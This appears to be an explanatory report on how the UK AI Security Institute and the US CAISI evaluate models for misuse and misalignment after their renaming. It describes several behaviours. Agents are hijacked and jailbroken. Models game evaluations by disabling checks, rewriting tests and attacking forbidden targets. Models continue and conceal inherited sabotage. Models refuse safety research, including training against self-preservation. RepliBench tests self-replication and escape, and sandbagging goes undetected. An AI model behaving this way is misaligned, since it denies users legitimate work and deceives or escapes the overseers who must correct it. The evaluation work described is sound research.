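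In a parallel to the British exclusion of bias, the White House plan also recommended that NIST delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that the framework never specifically mentioned misinformation. The recommendation concerned NIST's general guidance and did not remove any of the centre's tasks.

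### A third name, the same tasks

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the order that introduced the term "Super Intelligence", which is numbered 14434 according to Mills (2026), *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*. The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not mention the centre, but the centre's new name presumably followed from the order.

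The order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law. This can mislead readers who know the term from writing on AI risk, where it usually means a system far more capable than people. The British alignment team uses the term in that sense.

In November 2026, NIST's page for the renamed centre listed almost word for word the same tasks as in June 2025. "SI" had replaced "AI", and "NIST staff" had replaced the name of a NIST laboratory. The list still included "demonstrable risks" and the focus on adversaries' systems. The meaning of "SI" may yet change, because the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new legal definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

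### What the first critics objected to

Critics often called the British renaming a narrowing, but most did not have misalignment in mind. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who feared an exclusive focus on "a far narrower set of concerns and risks". His examples were bias, inequality, jobs and the environment. The research agenda partly addressed his concern three months later by including the labour market. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* similarly described what "safety" had added as misinformation and the effects of AI on society.

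Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, thought the partnership with the defence laboratory signalled that the government was turning to military uses of AI. She worried that systems that were not ready might then pass superficial checks made in the name of security. She wanted evaluators to be independent of the companies whose models they test, which the government institute's reliance on voluntary access makes difficult. Her objection is about the quality of testing, so it would apply equally to tests for misuse and for misalignment.

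Of these early critics, only Meyer made the claim that the narrowing interpretation depends on, and he did so before the institute published its agenda.

The table below compares stated tasks only. For Britain, "before" means the plan of November 2023, and "after" means Kyle's announcements and the research agenda. For the United States, "before" means Biden's 2023 definition of dual-use models and his 2024 instructions on testing, and "after" means Lutnick's list and the centre's tasks in the Action Plan.

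| Risk area | UK before | UK after | US before | US after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyber-attacks | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Only cybercrime named | Named, with a new team | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Expressly dropped | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |
| Manipulation and disinformation | Named | Named | Unmentioned | Named for adversaries' models only |
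| Self-replication and other autonomous behaviour | Named | Named | Named | Unmentioned |
| Evasion of human control | Named | Named | Named | Unmentioned as a test; control named as a research subject |
| Harmful acts that no user requested | Named once, as "tendencies" | Named, as planned propensity evaluations | Unclear | Named for adversaries' models only |

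## What has the US centre tested and published since June 2025?

Since June 2025 the US centre has mostly published assessments of Chinese models, along with some research on attacks against AI agents and on how to test them. None of its published findings comes from a test designed to measure how often a model does harm that nobody asked for. The closest is a study of models that cheated on the centre's own tests, and both sides of the dispute can cite it as support. The centre has published only a fraction of its work, and by late 2026 it had almost stopped publishing.

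### Assessments of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The performance gap was widest in hacking and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The centre also tested how easily people could get the models to follow malicious instructions. In a *hijacking* attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow such instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. When testers used a common *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets round a model's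 refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

Each of these tests includes a person who wants the harm. A hijacked agent looks misaligned because it does something its user never intended, but it is following an outsider's instructions, whereas no outsider prompted the sales-report break-in.

In one part of the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI instead measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones. In November 2025 CAISI ran a larger version of this test on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. This is the propensity evaluation that the AI Action Plan had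 requested, so CAISI is evidently able to build such evaluations.

The fullest of the later assessments is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published that July. Z.ai, a Beijing company, had released the model a month earlier with its weights open for anyone to download. The centre tested:

- general ability in software engineering, science and mathematics
- hacking ability, using competition puzzles and known flaws in part of the Chrome browser
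- resistance to hijacking
- safeguards, meaning how readily the model helps with harmful requests about hacking and biology

GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. This finding is useful for understanding misuse because a criminal can leave out what the attack is for.

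The hijacking test closely resembles the sales-report test. CAISI put the model to work in a simulated office, hid an attacker's instructions among the invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and recorded whether the model carried them out. The same office could be used for a propensity evaluation if testers removed the attacker's instructions and counted any harmful acts the model still committed. CAISI reports only how often the attacks succeeded.

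The capability scores can't fill this gap. To find out the most the American models could do, the centre ran them with some of their safeguards switched off, so those runs are a poor guide to how the public versions behave. It then combined the scores using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

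1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The centre uses θ, an estimate of a model's ability, for its main comparisons. A model has a one-half chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its θ. CAISI (2026) used this measure to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Two models could have the same θ even if one often breaks into servers unasked and the other never does.

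Six days after the GLM-5.2 report, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested another Moonshot model. In one exercise, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own "when directed to do so". The assessment therefore tested autonomy, but in pursuit of a goal the testers had given the model.

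The table shows which tests the centre reported for each Chinese model. The entries for the September 2025 evaluation come from the centre's summary of its findings.

| Test | DeepSeek, Sept 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Dec 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking on request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software, science and mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
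| Resistance to hijacking | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Readiness to help with harmful requests | Yes | No | No | Yes | Hacking only |
| Party narratives | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Harmful acts that nobody requested | No | No | No | No | No |

The last row is the best evidence for the view that evaluation narrowed from misalignment to misuse. It is striking because Lutnick's task list gave the centre a reason to run something like the sales-report test on adversaries' systems, to look for backdoors. Neither the GLM-5.2 report nor the centre's summary of its DeepSeek findings describes such a search, so on this point the published work is narrower than the stated task.

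Tests of skill at AI development, which the American institute ran in 2024, are also missing from the centre's published assessments since December 2025. Those assessments cover hacking, software, science, mathematics and, in one case, abstract reasoning. Lutnick's list has the same omission. A more innocent explanation is that the centre was assessing models it considered months behind the American frontier, which are not the models most likely to speed up AI research.

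### Flaws in American systems

The centre's published work covers American companies' systems as well as adversaries' models. In September 2025, CAISI (2025) announced that it had worked with the British institute, OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in the two companies' systems. The companies then described the resulting improvements on their own websites.

The centre later helped analyse a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and that every model was hijacked at least once. More capable models were not consistently harder to hijack. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but not the other way round.

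This research is about the security of American products, so it is not strictly true that the centre now examines only foreign models. The research still concerns people who attack AI systems. The American institute had already published hijacking experiments before it was renamed, so this interest did not come from the new name.

Defending an agent against hijacking may also limit the damage from misalignment. If a company blocks its agent from sending passwords to strangers, the block works whether the agent is following an attacker's email or taking a shortcut of its own. But filtering suspicious emails protects only against the attack. A hijacking score doesn't show which defence the company used, so it is weak evidence about how the agent would behave with no attacker present.

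### Models that cheat

By June 2026 the centre's research blog had four posts, one on the hijacking competition and three on measurement methods. The most relevant to this dispute is *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which staff members Hamin and Edelman published in December 2025.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the centre searched the records of tests it had already run. There were too many to read by hand, so language models read them first. Each model received a list of known cheats for the benchmark, with examples, and an "other" category for anything new. People then checked every case of successful cheating that the centre reported.

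CAISI found that some models had looked up the answers to benchmark tasks. One benchmark uses puzzles from past hacking competitions, in which the solver must break into a program to find a secret string of text. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 searched the internet for solutions that human competitors had posted, and copied the string. On another benchmark, which asks for repairs to real software, o3 downloaded a newer version of the program that already contained the fix.

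Other models had passed automatic scoring without doing the assigned task. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a fault that was causing a built-in check to fail, but disabled the check instead. GPT-4o had to bring down a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but flooded it with random data until it stopped responding.

Successful cheating was rare, accounting for well under 1 per cent of the test records on the puzzle and repair benchmarks, and just under 5 per cent on the benchmark that involved attacking servers through known flaws. Hamin and Edelman describe these rates as lower bounds. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model in the comparison tried at least once to guess a secret string instead of solving the puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts. More seriously, several models tried to rewrite the tests that would grade their repairs, and failed only because the scoring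 system restored the original tests first.

CAISI defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, and did not try to determine whether a model understood that its solution was not allowed. Its explanation of why cheating matters is the passage most open to dispute. It says that a model that copies an answer gets credit for a skill it may lack, and that an honest model looks worse by comparison. CAISI adds, in parentheses, that models' willingness to violate the spirit of users' instructions is "a separate and important issue with implications for real-world use".

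Those who think security framing narrowed evaluation can point out that the centre had records of models taking unintended routes and treated this behaviour as a measurement fault. Its suggested remedies include closing the loopholes, which makes the scores more accurate but also removes chances to see how a model behaves when a shortcut is available.

The centre also mentions a more direct test. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic had built versions of common benchmarks that no model could pass honestly. The pass rate therefore shows how often a model cheats successfully when cheating is the only way to pass. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. The centre has not published a test of this kind itself.

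Some evidence also supports the continuity reading. In the joint exercise on o1 in 2024, American specialists read transcripts to judge the difficulty of the puzzles and the model's skill. A year later, after "safety" had been dropped from its name, the centre was searching its records for things that models had done without being told to. Every model it named as having cheated successfully was American. The centre published these findings even though its orders to promote American AI might have given it a reason to withhold them.

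Another of the centre's remedies is to state the rules clearly in each task, which could even produce better evidence about misalignment. When the centre collected the software-repair records, it allowed models to use the internet to install programs they needed, so o3 may not have broken any explicit rule by downloading the newer code. If the instructions forbid such a download and a model does it anyway, the testers know that it disobeyed.

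The write-up is weaker evidence of continuity than it first appears, though. A team that cared only about hacking skill would have had the same reason to write it, because copied answers invalidate a hacking score. Only the remark in parentheses suggests a wider interest, and it doesn't show that the centre had a wider programme of testing.

The rates do not measure propensity, *p*, which is the share of jobs in which a model tries something unasked. They count successes, so they are closer to *p* × *c*. The records also came from different sets of models, with different numbers of attempts. In the hacking tests, the models had been told to attack something. The software repairs are closer to the sales-report example, because the job was innocent and o4-mini's repair would have disabled a check without telling the user.

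CAISI's later *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* again presents reading transcripts as a way to detect measurement problems.

### The unpublished work

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. By then it had published assessments of Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and earlier DeepSeek models. Even if the total includes these and the two joint reports of 2024, CAISI has not published most of its evaluations.

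The announcement gives some idea of what the unpublished tests are for. It refers to "national security-related capabilities and risks", and says developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, so his task list has had practical effects. All of this fits capability testing for misuse, but the agreements also cover assessments after release and "other research", which could include work on misalignment.

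According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, administration officials told the centre to take down the May announcement and to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. The Journal's unnamed sources said the centre kept testing models internally.

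The centre continued to publish at first, releasing its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July and its Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July, both about Chinese models. By November it had stopped publishing research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), although it had issued guidance on incidents in October. Late that month CAISI's web page still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment as news.

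The lack of published propensity tests is therefore much better evidence about Chinese models than about American ones. The centre downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on rented servers, so it did not need Z.ai's cooperation. It had been ordered to look for hidden malicious behaviour in such models. Lutnick also had a strong reason to publicise a bad result, having said the DeepSeek evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". If the centre had caught a Chinese model breaking into servers unasked, it would probably have said so. Most likely it either did not test for this or tested and found nothing.

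The centre has more reasons to stay silent about American models. Developers may want results on unreleased products kept private, some tests may be classified, and the centre's duty to resist foreign regulation gives it a motive to hold back embarrassing findings.

Secrecy is not a full explanation even here. The GLM-5.2 report includes hacking scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview with some safeguards off, which a security agency would normally consider more sensitive than a count of break-ins the model carried out without being asked. But a developer might mind the break-in count more, since a high hacking score can look like a sign of quality.

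The American institute published no propensity tests in 2024 either, so the clear decline is in reporting on new American models. The joint evaluations of 2024 tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, while the centre's assessments since June 2025 use American models mainly for comparison. Developers can still disclose what the centre finds in their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the security flaws in September 2025, but they decide what to include.

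## Has the UK institute gone on testing for misalignment?

Yes, and it has published more of this work since it was renamed than before. In November 2025, nine months after dropping "safety" from its name, the institute reported tests of whether leading models would sabotage research without being asked. A larger round followed in April 2026. The testers confirmed no case of a model starting sabotage on its own, although some models continued sabotage already under way. Seven of the eight models tested came from Anthropic, so the work has depended heavily on one company's cooperation.

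### A simulated AI laboratory

The UK institute has tested four models for a tendency to do AI safety research badly on purpose, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 ("Opus 4.5 Preview"), and OpenAI's GPT-5. AI companies increasingly use their own models as research assistants, including for safety research. A misaligned assistant could sabotage that research, and later models would be less safe without anyone knowing why.

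Another model, called the evaluator, simulates the laboratory and everything else the tested model encounters. The evaluator writes the tested model's standing instructions, sends it messages as a colleague would, and makes up the results when the tested model opens a file or runs a program. If the tested model refuses, or says that this looks like a test, the evaluator can rewind the conversation and try a different approach.

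The institute ran these tests with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. Its staff found that Petri's simulations were often unrealistic, for instance because the evaluator invented suspiciously convenient tools. They therefore inspected the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends while it works, and built an imitation of it as it might run inside Anthropic.

Each scenario combines four choices:

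- the purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or less quick to report its users to the authorities
- the job, such as writing training examples, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor to flag suspicious activity
- whether the research will change the tested model itself or some other model
- whether the tested model works alone or with a user

In one combination, the tested model has to write training examples that will make it less inclined to preserve itself. It could do the job properly, refuse, or sabotage the work by writing examples that look fine but are too weak to change anything. Nobody suggests sabotage to the model. This is the same kind of test as the one with the sales report.

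The scenarios put more pressure on the model than normal use would. In most of them, the evaluator was told to look for misalignment by convincing the tested model that the task was against its interests, without provoking an outright refusal. A high rate of sabotage would therefore have been a poor estimate of the rate in normal use, but a rate of zero is somewhat more reassuring because of that pressure.

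Another language model scored the transcripts, using notes on what good work, poor work and sabotage would look like in each scenario. It flagged a small share of the runs. People then read a subset of those and judged every one a false alarm, usually because the tested model had given a reasonable justification for a weaker choice. It is harder to know what the grader missed, and Souly and colleagues point out that they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on.

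### Could the models tell that it was a test?

The institute checked whether models could recognise the simulation as a test. It summarised everyday tasks from records of its own staff working with Claude Code, reran them in the simulation, and asked models to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. Models either compared two transcripts and chose the one more likely to come from a test, or judged whether a single session was a test.

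The simulation was convincing on everyday jobs. Most models did worse than chance in the side-by-side comparison, and the best, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the models could reliably pick out the sabotage scenarios when prompted, and their reasoning often mentioned the sensitivity of the situation and the stakes. The institute ran these comparisons only on the three Anthropic models.

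Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of suspicion does not necessarily invalidate the results, because a model given such sensitive work by a real company would presumably also be suspicious and behave the same way. That is reasonable as long as the real assignments look as unusual as the simulated ones. But if a company handed over its safety research in small, routine-looking pieces, a test that arouses suspicion would be a poor guide to what the model would do.

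Some models also mentioned, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Opus 4.5 Preview did so in 12.7 per cent of cases when it answered directly and 17.1 per cent when it reasoned in writing first. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 and 36.3 per cent of cases, respectively. GPT-5 never did, but the institute could not read its full reasoning, whereas it could read that of the Anthropic models.

### Open refusals

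The tests did find one unrequested behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview frequently refused to help with the safety research. Some of their stated objections were to its aim, for example that a model's self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances. Others were that an AI system should not take part in its own training, or that the change was too sweeping to make without human approval. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 hardly ever did.

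Fear of replacement does not seem to explain the refusals. They were about as common when the research concerned another model, and they depended mainly on the research's purpose.

When working alone, both models often marked a task as finished without attempting it. Souly and colleagues treat this as a form of refusal, because the system otherwise kept reminding the model to continue. After two or three reminders, the models sometimes changed course and did the work.

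The institute's staff saw the same behaviour outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help one of them reformat a description of the study's scenarios because that would assist research on deception.

An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, because the user knows about it and can give the job to someone else. The tendency to refuse still affects human control, since some of these models declined to help make AI systems easier to control, and a capability test would be unlikely to reveal it. The refusals also weaken the main finding a little, because a model cannot sabotage a job it has turned down.

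### Sabotage already begun

The institute repeated the exercise with newer models in 2026. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The suite had grown to 297 scenarios, and in all of them the model worked alone.

The testers again found no model that began sabotage unprompted. This time Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, so they had real opportunities to do the work badly, which makes the absence of sabotage more informative than in the first round. The true rate could still be above zero. If the institute ran each scenario once, for example, a rate of about 1 per cent would be compatible with the result.

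AISI also added a *continuation* test. A separate model produced realistic records of a research assistant sabotaging its work. The testers cut each record off partway and gave it to the tested model as the history of its own task. They then checked whether the model corrected the sabotage, at least disclosed it, or actively continued it. In the sales-report example, the model would receive a half-finished job in which someone has already stolen the password to the locked server.

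| Model | Round | Confirmed unprompted sabotage | Refusals | Actively continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | First | None | Uncommon | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | First | None | Frequent | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Preview | First | None | Frequent | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | First | None | Rare | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Second | None | Not stated | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Second | None | Not stated | 4% |
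| Claude Mythos Preview | Second | None | Near zero | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Second | None | Near zero | 0% |

At 7 per cent, Mythos Preview would continue the sabotage in about 70 of every 1,000 tasks it inherited partly sabotaged. AISI's summary of the results does not give the number of runs behind the percentages, so the difference between 3 and 4 per cent could be due to chance, and Opus 4.7's true rate could be low rather than zero.

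Mythos Preview also tended to hide its sabotage. AISI looked at cases in which the inherited history included reasoning about sabotage and the model then continued the sabotage. In 65 per cent of them, Mythos Preview discussed the sabotage in its private reasoning but presented the work as harmless in its visible output, compared with between 5 and 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why Mythos Preview differs so much from the others.

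AISI acknowledges that the continuation test is less direct evidence of misalignment than the original scenarios, because a model may never encounter such a history in real use. But companies do run several models together, and one may take over work that another has started. A model that continues sabotage might also be more likely to start it in an untested situation, though this remains an open research question.

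### What the tests could miss

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, which announced the institute's first results, warned that sophisticated models might sabotage research only when confident of success. Such a model would behave well in any test where it expected to be caught. The institute proposed searching harder for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic, but a more capable model is also more likely to recognise that it is being tested. In the second round, every model could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked.

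The scenarios also cover only one route to harm. They do not show whether a model would plant flaws in ordinary software, tamper with data or give its users bad advice on an important decision.

These limits seriously restrict what anyone can conclude about the models' safety, but they matter much less to the dispute over the institute, which is about what it tests for. The institute built a test of whether models misbehave on their own, then expanded it. If the security framing had narrowed its work to misuse, we would expect it to have stopped such testing.

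The wording of the first announcement fits well with the view that the institute has gone on testing for misalignment. The announcement ended with a job advertisement for people who wanted to do research that "increases the security of advanced AI systems" and to develop tests of alignment. The job was on the Red Team, which also attacks models' safeguards against misuse, so the security label evidently did not stop these specialists from working on misalignment.

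The word "continuity" may understate the change. In 2024 the institute had published two early tests of what models tend to do, but its main evaluations measured what they could do on request. The sabotage tests add substantially to that record. They did not appear until nine months after the renaming, so for most of 2025 it was harder to refute Meyer's early impression that the institute had lost interest in misbehaving AI.

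### The ability to escape

The institute has also measured abilities a model would need to escape human control. Its *RepliBench*, published in spring 2025, divides self-replication into four parts. A model would have to obtain its own weights and either money or computing power, set up a working copy on a new machine, and keep that copy running while people tried to regain control.

In one task, the model must open an account with a cloud-computing provider. In another, it must get a set of weights past security measures and onto another server. In a third, it must forge an identity document and a matching selfie to pass the kind of check banks use. The hardest tasks include one in which the model must make a copy of itself that can make further copies.

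The first trial tested seven models. The best had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Every model failed the identity check. AISI did not test the whole sequence. It reasoned that a model that cannot do the parts probably cannot do the whole, although one that can do every part might still fail to combine them.

Performance then rose quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were good at obtaining money and computing power but still struggled to set up copies of themselves and keep them running. The tasks are simpler than their real-world equivalents, and AISI thought it unlikely that models could yet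 replicate themselves outside a laboratory.

All of this is capability testing. In its trends report, AISI defines self-replication as a model copying itself "without being explicitly prompted", but in the tests the model is told what to do. AISI accepted in its summary of the findings that even a perfect score would not mean a model would try this spontaneously. It showed that *c* in the earlier formula was rising, which makes it more important to know *p*, the share of jobs in which a model would try unasked.

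In the trial, some models claimed to have completed tasks they had never started, and others skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. AISI reported this unrequested behaviour mainly as something that could distort its scores, much as the American centre did with cheating.

The institute came closer to measuring a tendency when it studied sandbagging. It ran an automatic monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests, looking for models that reasoned about doing badly on purpose. The monitor found none, although in a few cases a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. If the monitor could catch every instance, the true rate would be below roughly 0.1 per cent. AISI cautions that models might be sandbagging in ways its monitor cannot detect.

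The trends report has a chapter on loss of control, separate from its treatment of misuse, and lists loss of control among the "security-critical domains" that the AI Security Institute evaluates. This is the clearest published example of the institute treating an AI system's own behaviour as a security matter. The institute also said in a review of 2025 that it had deepened its tests of alignment, as well as those of hacking, chemistry and biology.

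The institute also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, which announced 60 grants in February 2026, with £27 million in total funding from the institute and its partners. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives the project's purpose as understanding and reducing risks such as "unintended autonomous behaviour or potential loss of control". The project is good evidence that ministers still think misalignment is worth public money. But it funds research and does not test models, so it cannot replace any evaluation the institute does not run.

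### Does misuse still dominate?

A critic could accept all of this and still argue that misalignment is a minor part of the institute's work. The institute's public list of its work allows a rough check. The count below includes each entry from February 2024 to 26 October 2026 once, whatever its length, under the label AISI gave it. It splits the entries at 14 February 2025, the day the institute was renamed. In the plain text of the list, 27 of the 97 entries have no label.

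| Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 17 | 18 |
| Red Team | 1 | 12 |
| Engineering | 0 | 6 |
| Control | 0 | 4 |
| Human Influence | 1 | 4 |
| Chem-Bio | 0 | 2 |
| Safety Cases | 3 | 0 |
| Model Transparency | 0 | 1 |
| Analysis | 0 | 1 |
| No label | 3 | 24 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

The labels do little to separate work on misalignment from work on misuse. The "Red Team" label grew most, but half of its 12 later entries are about misaligned behaviour or monitoring for it, and the other half are about jailbreaks, safeguards and similar security problems. The main hacking evaluations have no label, so a count by label would miss the institute's most obvious work on misuse.

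Classifying entries by title and summary is more informative, though it requires judgement. For this count, an entry is about misuse if it deals with cyber security, dangerous biology, crime, or attacks on models and their safeguards. It is about misalignment or loss of control if it deals with models acting against people's intentions, escaping, copying themselves or sandbagging, or with ways to oversee and control them. A post about what a model did unasked in a hacking test counts under misalignment.

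By this rule, the entries before the renaming include three on misuse and one on misalignment or loss of control. The later entries include about 20 on misuse and 18 on misalignment or loss of control. The rest mostly concern partnerships, testing methods and social effects. Another reader might classify a few entries differently, but only a very different rule would leave none on misalignment. Of the 18 later entries on misalignment or loss of control, 13 date from before July 2026, so the institute was not merely responding to the incident in its own tests that month.

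The critic is still partly right about evaluations. Many of the 18 entries describe defences, tools or capability tests such as RepliBench. Seven report on what models do unasked, and only three of those date from before July 2026. Seven of the entries on misuse measure how well models can hack, and five of those date from before July 2026. The institute's posts on major new models in spring 2026, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were about hacking.

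One line of work on loss of control may also have declined. In August 2024 the institute announced a series of *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and said they would focus on loss of control and autonomy. The only later entry presented as a safety case deals with safeguards against misuse. The institute may have taken up some of the same questions in its work on control.

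A count of posts cannot show how the institute divides its staff or money, because one post may report a year of experiments and another may be an announcement written in an afternoon. The total also rose from about two posts a month to between three and four, so the number of posts on almost any subject would have grown. The list also omits the work on dangerous science that the institute withholds. The count is good evidence that security framing did not confine the institute to misuse, but it does not reliably show which risk receives more attention.

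### Reliance on Anthropic

The sabotage tests relied heavily on Anthropic. The company supplied unreleased versions of three models and let the institute read its models' full reasoning. It also made the software the tests are built on and the programming assistant they imitate. In the first round, Sonnet 4.5 was both the evaluator and one of the tested models.

Some of this is due to the scenario, since a test of how models behave inside an AI company is more realistic with that company's help. The introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview confirms that the company gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, for tests of loss of control as well as hacking, weapons and manipulation. The introduction does not name the government organisations.

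Anthropic is under no obligation to keep letting the institute test its models. In September 2026, IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a Financial Times report that the company had not let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The Cabinet Office replied that the company and the institute still worked closely together, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release a week earlier.

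Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would keep further models from the institute. That interruption reportedly ended after 17 days.

The institute can usually test a model after its release, but by then it can no longer influence the version that customers receive. Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic's earlier arrangements gave the testers systems at several stages of development. Losing access to a model's private reasoning would weaken tests for sabotage more than tests for hacking, because Mythos Preview's disguised sabotage showed up in that reasoning, whereas a hacking test can be scored from the result alone.

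Lack of access does not explain every gap, though. Anyone can download the leading Chinese open-weight models, so the institute would not need a developer's permission to run the sabotage scenarios on them. It has tested several, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, but the posts on its list that name these models are about hacking. The institute may think Western AI companies are unlikely to use such models as research assistants.

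## What did cyber tests in 2026 reveal about uninstructed actions?

The tests showed that leading models, when told to hack one target, sometimes broke the rules of the task or attacked targets that nobody had mentioned. The UK institute had built the tests to measure how useful a model would be to a criminal, but in the summer of 2026 they produced the institute's clearest evidence of misalignment, including a case in which a model tried to deceive real people on the internet.

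### Forbidden shortcuts

The institute's hacking tests, like the puzzles in the American study of cheating, require a model to find a hidden string of text. Each task restricts which machines the model may attack and which methods it may use. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, measures how often models break these limits to reach the goal by a shortcut without being prompted to cheat. As at the US centre, a language model searched the records for cheating. It may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

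All five models that AISI tested, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. It puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1 per cent. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, so GPT-5.4 would have cheated in about 67. Common shortcuts included searching the internet for solutions and attacking machines other than the target. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, and AISI infers that training methods matter as well as ability.

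These rates include failed attempts, so they are a closer measure of *p*, the share of jobs in which a model tries something unasked, than the US centre's cheating figures. Both are poor guides to the sales-report example, because a model told to hack may treat rules more loosely than one doing office work.

The models' accounts of their own behavior were also unreliable. When the institute asked the models afterwards what they had done, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their private reasoning often did not mention it either.

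The UK institute began with whether people can trust a model to do what they intended, in ordinary use as well as in tests, whereas the US centre had dealt mainly with spoiled scores. The institute also described a model that was given a task that a set-up error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

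### Four days in July

A week after that publication, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. It had left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

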